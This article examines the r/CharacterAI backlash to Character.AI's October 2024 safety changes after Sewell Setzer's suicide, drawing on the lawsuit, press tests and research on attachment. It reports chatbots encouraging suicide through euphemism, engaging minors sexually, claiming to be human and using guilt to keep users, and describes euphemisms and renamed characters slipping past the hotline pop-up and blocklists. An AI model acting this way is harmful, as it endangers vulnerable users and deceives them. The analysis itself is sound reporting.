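# The r/CharacterAI user backlash against Character.AI's safety changes of October 2024

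## Character.AI, Sewell Setzer's death and the lawsuit

Character.AI is an American chatbot service where people talk to fictional personas. On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, sued the company behind it over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Within about two days the company had announced new safety measures and removed a group of chatbots. By then users had also filled r/CharacterAI, the service's main forum on Reddit, with protests that their companions were gone or had become bland. VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (2024) covered the lawsuit, the company's changes and the protests on 23 October.

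### How a character worked in 2024

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. At Google they had developed a chatbot that the company declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. Character.AI offered millions of chatbots, which users call characters or bots.

Much of the public detail on how users built a character comes from the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). In it, Garcia's lawyers, including Matthew Bergman and Meetali Jain, drew on the company's help pages. A user filled in a form with a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting that opened every chat. A longer field, the definition, accepted any text, most commonly sample dialogue showing how the character should talk. The user then made the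 character public, private or open only to people with a link.

The company's large language model wrote everything a character said after the greeting. It took the definition and the conversation so far as input and wrote the next line in the persona's voice by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. The definition influenced what the model wrote, but the model did not always follow it. Garcia's lawyers tested this by building their own characters. They instructed one never to kiss anyone or be sexual, and the model wrote a kiss after a few exchanges. They told another never to curse, and it listed swear words on request, though it complied less readily in a new chat. These tests took about two hours and were done for a lawsuit, so they don't show how often characters strayed from their instructions. They do show that a character's behavior depended on both the user's definition and the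 company's model. A change to the model could therefore alter a great many characters at once, even if their definitions stayed the same.

The model's replies depended on the chat history, so a conversation of several months accumulated names, plots and endearments that a new chat with the same character would lack. Users could not restore these by retyping the character's definition. The company advertised chatbots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you", and Garcia (2025) later told a US Senate committee that this memory was one of the features that hooked children. Users could also rewrite a character's reply, and an "edited" label then appeared beside it.

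Before users saw a reply, it had to pass "the filter", their name for the automatic system that blocks or replaces messages that break the platform's content rules. Those rules prohibited pornography, which a company spokesperson told 404 Media it would not support "at any point in the future". The filter didn't stop all sexual content. In August 2024 Garcia's lawyers opened an account with a declared age of 13, and during one role-play session a notice about inappropriate content appeared eight times, but the replies that got through were still sexual. Even before the lawsuit became public, reviews in Apple's App Store from that July and August complained of the opposite problem, saying the company had tightened a filter that used to let far more through.

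The terms of service set a minimum age of 13 in the United States and 16 in the European Union, but VentureBeat could not establish how the company enforced either limit. The app was rated 12+ in Apple's store until about July 2024, when the rating changed to 17+. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who broke the story of Setzer's death, reported that the service had more than 20 million users, who spent an average of over an hour a day on it. The company declined to tell him how many were under 18. Most users paid nothing, but a subscription called c.ai+ offered faster replies, early access to new features and a way to skip the waiting room at busy times for $9.99 a month. Garcia's lawyers estimated that it had about 139,000 subscribers, which would be less than 1% of users.

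r/CharacterAI had about 1.5 million members in October 2024. They posted screenshots of chats, reported outages and argued about changes to the model and the filter. They also discussed how attached they were to their characters, and Roose noticed how often the words "obsessed" and "addicted" came up. Some described feeling lonely or abandoned when the app went down, or angry when a new feature or filter made a character behave differently.

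### Sewell Setzer

Most of what is known about Setzer's use of the app comes from his chat logs, his journal, a police report and his family's recollections. He started on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. Barron (2025) followed the logs month by month in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*. At first Setzer tried many characters, including a schoolteacher and several therapists. By the summer he had settled on a version of Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from HBO's television series *Game of Thrones*, that another user had written without HBO's permission. Many of the chats were romantic or sexual. In others, Roose writes, the character was a friend who listened and gave advice.

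That summer Setzer gave up basketball. In the autumn he received repeated disciplinary notices at school, where he had rarely been in trouble before. Late in 2023 he began paying for c.ai+ with a debit card that his parents thought he used for snacks. They sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew about Character.AI, and the therapist advised spending less time on social media.

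He wrote to characters about suicide several times, and their replies varied. One therapist character urged him to talk to his family or call a crisis line. The Daenerys character also objected when he wrote about suicide explicitly, but Barron found that its replies encouraged him when he wrote about death indirectly, in the language of their shared story. This is roughly what one would expect of a program that predicts each line from the lines before it, since those lines told a love story about reunion.

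Google engineers had run into the same problem years earlier with Meena, the chatbot Shazeer and De Freitas built there. Former Google employees told Barron that the team could teach Meena to handle a direct statement about suicide but struggled with the metaphors and euphemisms that people in distress often use. These sources are anonymous and were talking about a different product. However, Romal Thoppilan, the Google engineer who wrote the internal memo on how Meena should handle such conversations, left with the founders to join Character.AI, so at least one person at the new company probably understood the difficulty.

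On 23 February 2024, after Setzer had talked back to a teacher, his parents took away his phone and told him he would get it back at the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about the character, and he tried to reach the app through his mother's Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone, opened Character.AI, and died by suicide that evening. (The date is not in serious doubt, although Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, mistakenly gives the month as April.)

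The chat logs and the order of events make it plausible that Character.AI contributed to Setzer's death, but they cannot show what would have happened without it. Garcia's lawyers relied heavily on the fact that his mental health declined after he started using the app. They also cited the therapist's view that he had some kind of addiction, though the therapist was thinking of social media. Roose, who was sympathetic to Garcia, cautioned that adolescent mental health problems rarely have a single cause.

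Accounts also differ on what Setzer believed. According to the complaint, he was too young to understand that the character was not real. Roose writes that Setzer knew no human was typing and grew attached anyway. Setzer's journal doesn't quite settle the question, since he wrote there of the character as someone who loved him and was waiting for him. The difference matters because a clearer warning label might correct a mistaken belief but would do little about an attachment that never depended on one.

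Garcia came to believe that her son was grieving in his last days. She told Barron that she had at first seen a screen addiction, but after reading the chats and the journal she concluded that she had unknowingly cut him off from a companion when she took his phone. She formed this interpretation afterwards, and there is no way to check it. If she is right, the sudden loss of a character was part of what endangered him. Eight months later, users of r/CharacterAI also complained of sudden loss.

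### The complaint and the first replies

Garcia sued in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, on behalf of herself and her son's estate. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The eleven counts included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Besides damages, she asked for court orders requiring warnings, better filtering and limits on the use of minors' data, and for the destruction of models the company had improperly trained on that data.

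None of this reached a jury, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) retells much of the story, but it does not establish that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, because a judge must assume they are when deciding whether a case may proceed.

Garcia's lawyers focused on who writes a character's lines because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If the characters' words belonged to the users who created them, the law might have protected the company. The lawyers therefore argued that Character.AI was a product with a faulty design, that its own model generated everything after the greeting, and that users had no real control over the characters they made. The first two claims fit the way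 the system worked. The third is overstated, even on the lawyers' own evidence, because the character instructed not to swear followed that instruction somewhat better on the second attempt.

The most serious allegation was that the service had engaged a child in sexual role-play. The complaint reproduces sexual exchanges between Setzer and several characters, and Garcia's lawyers alleged that he had mentioned his age in his chats. They also reported that when they tested the service in August 2024 as a user who said they were 13, it recommended characters that soon turned the conversation sexual. In one of these chats the tester typed 80 words and the model produced 4,135, so it is hard to argue that the user was leading the conversation.

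After reviewing Setzer's account, Character.AI told Roose that someone, presumably Setzer, had edited some of the character's more graphic replies. Garcia's lawyers acknowledged the "edited" labels but said they couldn't know whether the original text was milder or worse. Roose reported that most of the messages Setzer received had no such label. He also reported that he could recreate many similar conversations on his own account.

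A second group of allegations concerned human-like design. While the model prepared a reply, the screen showed the three dots that messaging apps use to show someone is typing. Characters stammered and said "Uhm". Many insisted, when asked, that they were real people, including one called "Mental Health Helper" that was talking to a tester posing as a 13-year-old. Users saw a line in small type saying that everything characters said was made up, but the lawyers called it inadequate when the character on the same screen was saying the opposite. They also cited a Google research paper, co-written by both founders, which acknowledged that people attribute human qualities to conversational programs even when they know better. The paper is good evidence that the founders knew of this effect, but weaker evidence for the further claim that they set out to deceive, because staying in character also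 makes role-play enjoyable for people who know they are talking to a program.

Of the complaint's claims, the charge of weak safeguards has the most independent support. Roose reported in October 2024 that the service had no parental controls and no safety features specific to minors. Character.AI had only recently added a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line, and it was not active when Setzer died in February. In October, Roose could still hold conversations about depression and self-harm without triggering it.

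The lawyers' proposed remedies were designs that the company could have chosen instead. It could have restricted the service to adults, used the subscription fee as a barrier to children, offered parental controls, or removed the human-like features, even the characters' use of the word "I". Restricting the service to adults would have excluded teenagers without changing the characters for adults, while removing "I" would have changed them for everyone.

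The suit named Google because of its history with the founders and an August 2024 deal, worth $2.7 billion, in which it licensed Character.AI's model and rehired both men. Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had contributed money, staff and technology and was in effect a co-creator. A Google spokesman denied that the company had any part in developing Character.AI, according to Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024).

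Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, called the death "a tragic situation" in a statement to Roose and noted that the company's rules already prohibited promoting or depicting suicide. On 23 October the company wrote on X that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and linked to a blog post about its safety measures that did not mention Setzer. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had introduced numerous protections over the previous six months and would change its models for users under 18. James Steyer, the head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media (2024), considered the company's practices negligent and called for age verification and mental health safeguards on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort.

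## What the company changed in October 2024 and what users protested against

Character.AI described its new measures in a blog post that it linked to on X on 23 October 2024, the day after Garcia sued. It had already added a pop-up pointing to a suicide hotline and removed a group of characters along with users' chats. It promised four other measures without giving dates. In r/CharacterAI posts quoted by VentureBeat that day, users complained that characters had been deleted and that others had become dull. Only the complaint about deletions clearly matches something the company had done.

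| Measure | Status on 23 October 2024 | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up pointing to a suicide hotline | Live | All |
| Removal of flagged characters and the chats with them | Done | Anyone who used those characters |
| Model changes to reduce sensitive or suggestive content | Promised | Under 18 |
| Better detection of messages that break the rules | Promised | All |
| Revised "not a real person" disclaimer | Promised | All |
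| Notice after an hour's session | Promised | All |

### How the measures worked

The pop-up appeared when a user typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. According to GZERO Media, the company said it had added the pop-up within the previous six months, so it was not a response to the lawsuit. A user could ignore it and keep chatting with the same character.

The removals relied partly on blocklists, which are lists of names or terms used to find forbidden characters. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* quoted the company as saying that it used "industry-standard and custom blocklists" and also acted on user reports. The company had recently removed some characters "flagged as violative" and would add them to its custom blocklists, which presumably meant that users could not recreate them under the same names. It also told users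 that they "won't have access to their chat history with the Characters in question". The company announced the removals after making them, so users who first learned of them from the announcement could no longer save their chats.

Character.AI promised to change its models for users under 18 so that characters would be less likely to produce sensitive or suggestive replies. The filter already checked what characters wrote, and better detection would apply to what users typed.

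The last two promises were reminders. BGR's *Family sues after teen obsessed with Character.AI commits suicide* (2024) printed the new disclaimer, which began "This is an AI chatbot and not a real person" and told users to treat everything it wrote as fiction. It replaced the small-type line that Garcia's lawyers had called inadequate. The second reminder was a notice that users would see after an hour's session. BGR described it as a time limit, but according to TechRadar it would only ask users whether they wanted to keep going. Neither reminder would delete or alter a character, and the posts VentureBeat quoted mention neither.

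In mid-November the company published a second update, which it called a roadmap. Harrison Dupré reported for the technology site Futurism, in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*, that the same four measures were still promises with no firm timeline. The only new detail was that teenagers would get a separate model with stricter guidelines.

### What users objected to

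VentureBeat took its examples from screenshots that an AI commentator posted on X, and also found complaints in the feedback channel of the service's Discord server. It quoted two Reddit posts at length. No one has published how many users objected, how many approved or how many were adults. The posts therefore show what some people were angry about, but not how common the anger was on the forum or across the service.

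One of the two posts came from a c.ai+ subscriber who had lost every chat with a Targaryen theme. Setzer's favorite character was modeled on a queen from the Targaryen family in *Game of Thrones*. The subscriber had made some of the deleted characters, and some of the conversations had gone on for months. The subscriber insisted that the chats contained "Nothing inappropriate!" and threatened to cancel the subscription and delete the app.

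This complaint closely matches the removals, and the company had confirmed the loss of chat histories. The company had good reason to act against these characters, since Setzer had chatted with one of them. But if it selected characters by name or theme, it would also have deleted harmless stories. It could have stopped the characters from replying without removing the old chats, although it may not have wanted to keep displaying any that broke its rules.

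The subscriber's payments made the loss feel worse, but they add little to the argument. The subscription did not guarantee that a particular character would stay, and free users could lose just as many months of conversation.

The other post was about quality. Its writer found the characters "soulless" and the stories "hollow, bland, and incredibly restrictive", and attributed this to a ban on every theme that was not "child-friendly". The writer added that the site "was never really meant for kids in the first place", but the company had admitted users from the age of 13. VentureBeat's only figures on age came from a statistics site that had no category for minors. The writer also overstated the loss of adult themes. In November Harrison Dupré found that a character with more than 80,000 conversations, whose profile described a sexually predatory uncle, was still live after she had reported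 it to the company.

The writer's underlying complaint, that adults had to follow rules written with children in mind, is more persuasive. Adults and teenagers used the same service, so any restriction on everyone's characters limited what adults could write. Some users proposed that the company make a separate, more restricted product for under-18s and leave the main one less censored. They evidently accepted that teenagers needed protection but objected to having it applied to themselves. The company later moved some way toward this idea. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said it was creating "a fundamentally different experience for teen users" from the one for adults.

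Even a separate product for adults would have needed rules to address some safety concerns. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play on Character.AI, recommends weighing the protection of minors against legitimate creative uses of romantic and sexual content, but also warns that adults can use childlike characters to rehearse exploitation under cover of fiction.

VentureBeat quoted no user who welcomed the October changes, so it is hard to say how much support they had. Some users shared the worry behind the changes. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found a small group of posts warning that companion apps could expose minors to explicit content. About a fifth of all the posts it analyzed described unwanted or troubling behavior by chatbots, including uninvited sexual advances. People who complained about such advances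 may have wanted a stricter, or at least better, filter.

### Whether the safety measures made characters bland

The timing rules out the most obvious explanation for the "soulless" characters, the company's model for teenagers. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company said on 12 December it had developed this model "in the past month", which is about three weeks after the complaints at the earliest. The model was also for minors only, so it can't explain why adults found their characters duller in October.

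Safety work could still have affected adults through changes to the language model. Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, summarized the October post for a cryptocurrency news site and wrote that the company continually trained its model to follow its content rules. Adults and minors presumably shared one model until the company introduced a separate one for teenagers, so further training would have changed the characters for both. This makes the complaint plausible, but it doesn't show that the company changed the model that week, and neither VentureBeat nor TechRadar reported that it had.

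Users had made nearly the same complaint in June 2024, with no lawsuit or safety announcement to prompt it. In 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*, people described characters that had become curt, forgetful and repetitive. One woman dated the change to around 22 June, just after some of her best weeks on the service. She had been talking to several versions of Astarion, from the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate*, and had chosen among them for their different personalities. After the change, they seemed interchangeable, remembered only the last message or two, and kept asking whether they could ask her a question.

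Many of these users said they were not looking for sexual role-play. One complained that a fighter from the video game *Street Fighter* would no longer fight. A company spokesperson told 404 Media that there had been no "major changes", but that the company was always testing small adjustments and some users might have encountered a test version. If so, two people could have accurately described different experiences with the same character. The company did not say what it had been testing.

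When 404 Media asked users whether the changes had distressed them, one said the filter was boring but did not affect their mental health. The woman with the Astarion characters said she had other hobbies and was not badly affected, though she could see how others might be.

Complaints like these have been common for most of the app's life. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) covers 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI posted between May 2023 and September 2025, each matched to the version of the app available at the time. Average ratings rose and fell between versions, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Recurring complaints in the 53,927 one- and two-star reviews included filtering, declining quality, poor memory, login failures and advertising, and "Bring back old c.ai" was one of the most frequent phrases.

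Munira and Manikonda acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a new version from the effects of other events at the time. They counted a change of more than 0.3 stars as a "shock", a low threshold because the average change between versions was also about 0.3. The company could also alter the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app, and this method would miss the date of any such change. The study is more useful as a check on the tone of the protests. Negative reviews contained little openly angry or sad language, and only slightly more after a shock. Either the furious posts quoted in the press were not typical of dissatisfied users, or people write differently on Reddit than in an app store.

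Users had no reliable way to tell what had changed. *Technically Love* found that they often blamed shorter or shallower replies on a model update or stricter censorship, and asked one another whether anything had changed at all. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, attributes some of their frustration to a technical limit, the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In a long role-play, early events eventually fall outside this window, and the character seems to forget them. A user who noticed this in the week of a safety announcement could easily have blamed the announced changes.

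The evidence doesn't show that the new safety measures made characters worse in October 2024, although some may well have become worse then. The June complaints suggest that users would have reported bland characters that autumn even without the measures.

### The removal of Harry Potter and other Warner Bros. characters

A second wave of deletions followed the roadmap, in late November 2024 or possibly the first days of December. In mid-December, TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* described the purge as recent. Harrison Dupré reported in *Users Furious as Character.AI Deletes Countless Beloved “Harry Potter” Chatbots* that posts about the missing characters had flooded r/CharacterAI since the previous day. One deleted chatbot, a version of Severus Snape, a teacher in the *Harry Potter* stories, had accumulated 47.3 million user chats. One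 person on X mourned it as "the only good thing in my life".

Character.AI had also deleted characters from *Game of Thrones*, the DC superhero comics and the *Looney Tunes* cartoons. Warner Bros. Discovery, a media company, held the film rights to all of them. Harrison Dupré saw no reason for Character.AI to delete such popular characters without outside pressure. The company replied to her questions through a public relations firm, and she published the reply in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back*. The company repeated the October wording about blocklists and characters "flagged as violative", and said that it also removed characters reported for breaching copyright. It did not say whether Warner Bros. Discovery had asked for the removals.

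The mention of copyright was probably not a new explanation. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* describes the reply as a restatement of the earlier safety post, and Anderson's summary from 23 October already lists copyright law among the grounds for removal. The company had therefore used one announcement from the start to cover two quite different reasons for deleting a character.

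Copyright is a much more likely reason than safety for the deletion of Bugs Bunny. The Targaryen characters were also unlicensed, but one of them was at the center of Garcia's lawsuit, so the company could have deleted them in October for either reason or both. The reason matters for the users' proposal of a separate product for teenagers. That might have let adults keep characters that the company considered unsafe for children, but it would not have made unlicensed ones legal. Motives were mixed in at least one later case too. When Disney demanded the removal of its characters in September 2025, OECD's *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* (2025) recorded both copyright infringement and harm to children.

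The deletions were also patchy, apparently because the company was matching names. Most characters called "Severus Snape" disappeared, while "Husband Snape" and "Dad Snape" survived. "Sirius Black" was mostly gone, but "Sirius Orion Black" still worked. Users got around the list by calling Harry Potter "the boy who lived". Matching names is an easy way to find unlicensed characters, but it doesn't test how a character behaves, so it will miss harmful characters with ordinary names and remove gentle ones whose names are on the list.

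### Tests of the hotline pop-up

The pop-up had a similar weakness. About a week after the October announcement, Harrison Dupré's *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* described 16 conversations with characters that offered support to people in mental distress. Futurism's testers made many direct statements of suicidal intent, but only two specific phrases triggered the pop-up, in three of the conversations. The testers could dismiss it and continue, and in one chat it never came back even though they insisted that the danger was real.

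The sixteen conversations show that the system could miss plain statements of intent. They are too few to estimate how often the pop-up failed across the service, and Futurism had picked characters it already considered worrying. The hints and metaphors in Setzer's chats would have been harder to detect than plain statements, and the testers found that a simple euphemism got past both the pop-up and the ordinary content warning.

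Some of the characters claimed expertise in crisis intervention, though Futurism found no evidence that a real expert had made any of them. One had 1.5 million chats and opened with a suicide scenario. Kelly Green, who researches suicide prevention at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the conversations and worried that such role-play reinforces suicidal thinking and draws people away from things that might help them. She thought the characters might especially attract teenagers who were reluctant to talk to an adult.

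The company did not answer Futurism's questions, but after receiving them it seems to have expanded the list of phrases that trigger the pop-up. Several phrases that had failed to trigger it now did, though close variants still failed. By the time of the November roadmap, the company also appeared to have restricted the word "suicide" in character profiles. Harrison Dupré could still start new chats with some of the same characters, and she judged that the pop-up worked hardly any differently. When Futurism later ran a test from an account with a stated age of 14, a character discussed self-harm at length and no warning or helpline appeared.

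Users who lost harmless stories and critics who found dangerous characters still online could therefore both be right. The company had deleted months of some people's conversations, while others could still talk about suicide with an unqualified "crisis" character. More deletions of the same kind would have erased more harmless stories without necessarily removing the dangerous characters. Kentucky's attorney general has since alleged that characters encouraged self-harm in conversations from 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce that behavior in October 2026, after the company had added further safeguards.

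## What studies found about attachment to chatbots and their sudden change

The subscriber who lost months of Targaryen chats in October 2024 was far more upset than most people are by a software update. Researchers attribute such reactions to attachment, an emotional bond that makes a user seek out a particular character and feel distressed when it disappears. They have studied several sudden changes to companion chatbots, mostly by reading what users posted online. They have good evidence that many users were distressed, but they know much less about how long the distress lasted or whether users were better off afterwards.

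### How attachment forms

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. De Freitas (2026) applies it to chatbots in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. He looks for four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close to the other party, suffering when separated, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to cope with the rest of life. He finds all four among users of companion chatbots, though he considers the evidence for the last tentative.

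Long-term studies cited in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users' attachment to chatbots grows as they confide in them. A user tells a character something private, the character replies warmly, and the user finds it easier to say more next time. The paper also cites research suggesting that people become attached when they are distressed and lack human company.

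Talking to a character for comfort can become a habit because the character replies at once at any hour, even when friends are asleep or busy. A user can go back to it every time something goes wrong. The story they share in the chat history also attaches the user to that particular character, so a surviving "Husband Snape" could not replace the Snape an attached user had lost.

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people in relationships with chatbots. They found that these relationships tended to grow out of ordinary practical use rather than a search for a companion.

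De Freitas adds that users may come to feel responsible for a companion. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to leave. Someone who quits loses a source of comfort and may also feel they are abandoning somebody.

### Deletion, personality change and blocked replies

When a company deletes a character along with its chats, as Character.AI did in October 2024, the user can no longer talk to the character or reread their story.

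When a chatbot's personality changes, its name, picture and often its chats remain. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users recognize a companion by certain traits, and feel they have lost it when an update disrupts several of them at once. The loss is confusing because the character still answers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compare it to what the psychologist Pauline Boss calls ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone, as with a relative who has dementia.

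A blocked reply is a smaller loss, at least at first, because the filter stops one message and may leave the character otherwise unchanged. Users often blame the company and think of the character as intact but trapped, so they look for ways around the restriction. Many blocked replies can still amount to a personality change, since a character that keeps refusing affection will seem cold.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues analyzed about 800 Reddit posts. Most came from a set of 86,551 that a language model had flagged as possibly describing a discontinuation, meaning any event that breaks a user's connection to a companion chatbot. More than four-fifths of the flagged posts were from r/CharacterAI. Users who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final were more likely to look back and move on. People who had ended the relationship themselves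 seemed to find closure more easily.

These patterns are plausible, but the differences between types of loss are probably less clear-cut than the paper's text suggests. Its summary table lists repeated attempts to fix things under every type, including losses that users considered final and endings they had chosen. People who choose to quit may also already be more ready to move on.

### What teenagers wrote on r/CharacterAI

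*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examined posts by teenagers on the forum where the October protests took place. The researchers searched for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing terms such as "addict", "attach", "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit", and got 6,133 results. After they removed duplicates and deleted posts, a language model picked out those whose writers said or clearly implied that they were 13 to 17 years old. The researchers then checked its choices by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

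They then sorted the posts by theme, using six signs of behavioral addiction: the activity dominates a person's life, regulates their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with other things they care about, and draws them back after they quit. The table lists the most relevant themes.

| What the post described | Posts | Share of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration at their own use | 60 | 18.9% |
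| Feeling attached to bots | 43 | 13.5% |
| Putting the app before everything else | 40 | 12.6% |
| Realizing that their use was unhealthy | 40 | 12.6% |
| Being upset over updates | 22 | 6.9% |
| Using the app less after new social contact | 18 | 5.7% |
| Leaving because the app was "too censored" | 17 | 5.4% |
| Returning after quitting | 15 | 4.7% |

One teenager upset over updates had lost several favorite characters. They called this dependence "very unhealthy" but added that the loss "still hurts". Another teenager cried over a bot that was down, because they had "a whole life story going" with it. These quotes are inexact because the researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them. Among those who left, one quit when the filter began blocking even hugs. Another had spent more than ten hours a day on the app and enjoyed it less once the company banned violent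 content.

Restrictions therefore distressed some teenagers and helped others stop. Spending less time on the app may well be good for those who left because it had become boring, but the researchers did not follow anyone to find out whether they slept better, saw more of their friends or found another chatbot. Six posts mentioned trying similar sites. Namvarpour and colleagues think the stricter filters pushed teenagers away without addressing the needs that had brought them to the app. It is more hopeful that some teenagers gradually stopped using the app after making friends or starting a relationship, since they had found elsewhere some of what they wanted from it.

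These percentages don't estimate how common attachment or distress is among teenage users, because the search terms favored posts about overreliance. The term "quit", for example, would bring in people who had left or wanted to. Teenagers who used the app happily and in moderation had little reason to write such posts. The study also pools more than two years of updates, so it can't isolate the effect of the October 2024 changes.

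*Technically Love* examines 3,292 posts about romance with chatbots, mostly from forums for Replika and Character.AI. The filter comes up often in these posts too, and about a quarter of them concern platform rules and moderation. One user complained that the filter now blocked a kiss on the neck, though it had allowed sex the month before. Others were disappointed that a paid subscription did not restore the lost intimacy. Many of these users recommended less restricted services to one another, and several quit an app but remained interested in chatbot romance. A stricter filter may therefore push some attached users to a less careful company.

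### Replika and GPT-4o

The closest precedent is a change to the companion app Replika that also began with concern about children. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

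*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the jump was probably not due to the season or a general dislike of updates.

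The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases that suggested a mental health problem rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. In only 34 did users explicitly describe a struggle, though nearly all of those users blamed the change. Posts mentioning refunds rose more sharply, from 3 to 321.

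De Freitas and colleagues also asked whether users felt loss or just disappointment. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever and rate their reactions out of 100. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing a favorite app, but they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than any other product, though less than a pet (75). These participants were probably more devoted than most users, because the researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums with the chief executive's help.

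In a further experiment, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and rejecting. Average mourning was 8 out of 100 when nothing changed and 51 when the companion turned cold. If the company also offered to restore the old companion, mourning over the cold one fell to 39. The same offer raised mourning to 16 when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. The experiment shows that coldness alone can produce a sense of loss, even when no sexual feature is removed, but participants only imagined the update, and people may predict their own grief badly.

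In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, a general assistant that some people had come to treat as a companion. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* later gave 13 February 2026 as the model's final shutdown date.

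Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts on X, written over nine days by just 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to make claims about users' rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to use language of grief and betrayal. The link with rights is partly to be expected, since complaining about a loss of choice is close to making a claim about rights. Still, the results suggest that grief over a companion and anger at having no say are partly separate complaints, both of which r/CharacterAI users had made in October 2024.

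De Freitas reports a later comparison of the two cases, which found that the Replika change produced more sadness and talk of total loss. In both cases, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

### Whether a safety change can itself do harm

Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that a safety change can hurt the people it is meant to protect. The most attached users are often lonely or anxious, with few other sources of comfort. A sudden change takes that comfort away from them, usually without a farewell, and other people may mock them for grieving over a chatbot. They support restrictions on minors but note that some users called Character.AI's later ban on open-ended chat for under-18s "absolute hell".

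Companion chatbots give users some real comfort, which a sudden change can take away. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness, and a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

One could argue that the distress shows how dependent these users had become, and that a safety change ought to reduce such dependence. Some of the posts in Namvarpour and colleagues' study fit this view. One teenager had skipped classes to use the app, and another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that followed Replika users' online language over two years. The app gave them support, but its use coincided with more signs of distress. The researchers suspect that human relationships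 came to seem too much effort to users, although people whose lives were getting worse may also have turned to Replika more. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports a similar concern from Stanford researchers about Character.AI users with few social contacts.

Users' distress alone doesn't show whether they were dependent on a chatbot or grieving normally. Namvarpour and colleagues count being upset over an update as withdrawal, a sign of addiction, while De Freitas would count it as separation distress, a sign of any attachment, including a healthy one to a parent. The label depends on the framework the researchers chose before reading the posts. To tell dependence from ordinary grief, they would need to know whether the chatbot had been harming the rest of the user's life and whether that life improved once it was gone, but posts about deleted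 characters rarely include either detail.

The argument from harm shows that abrupt changes hurt users and that companies should take this into account. The Replika posts cover less than a month after the change, so they don't show that the harm lasts. Nor does the argument show that the harm outweighs the danger removed. If a character encourages self-harm, the company should take it down at once, even though somebody will miss it.

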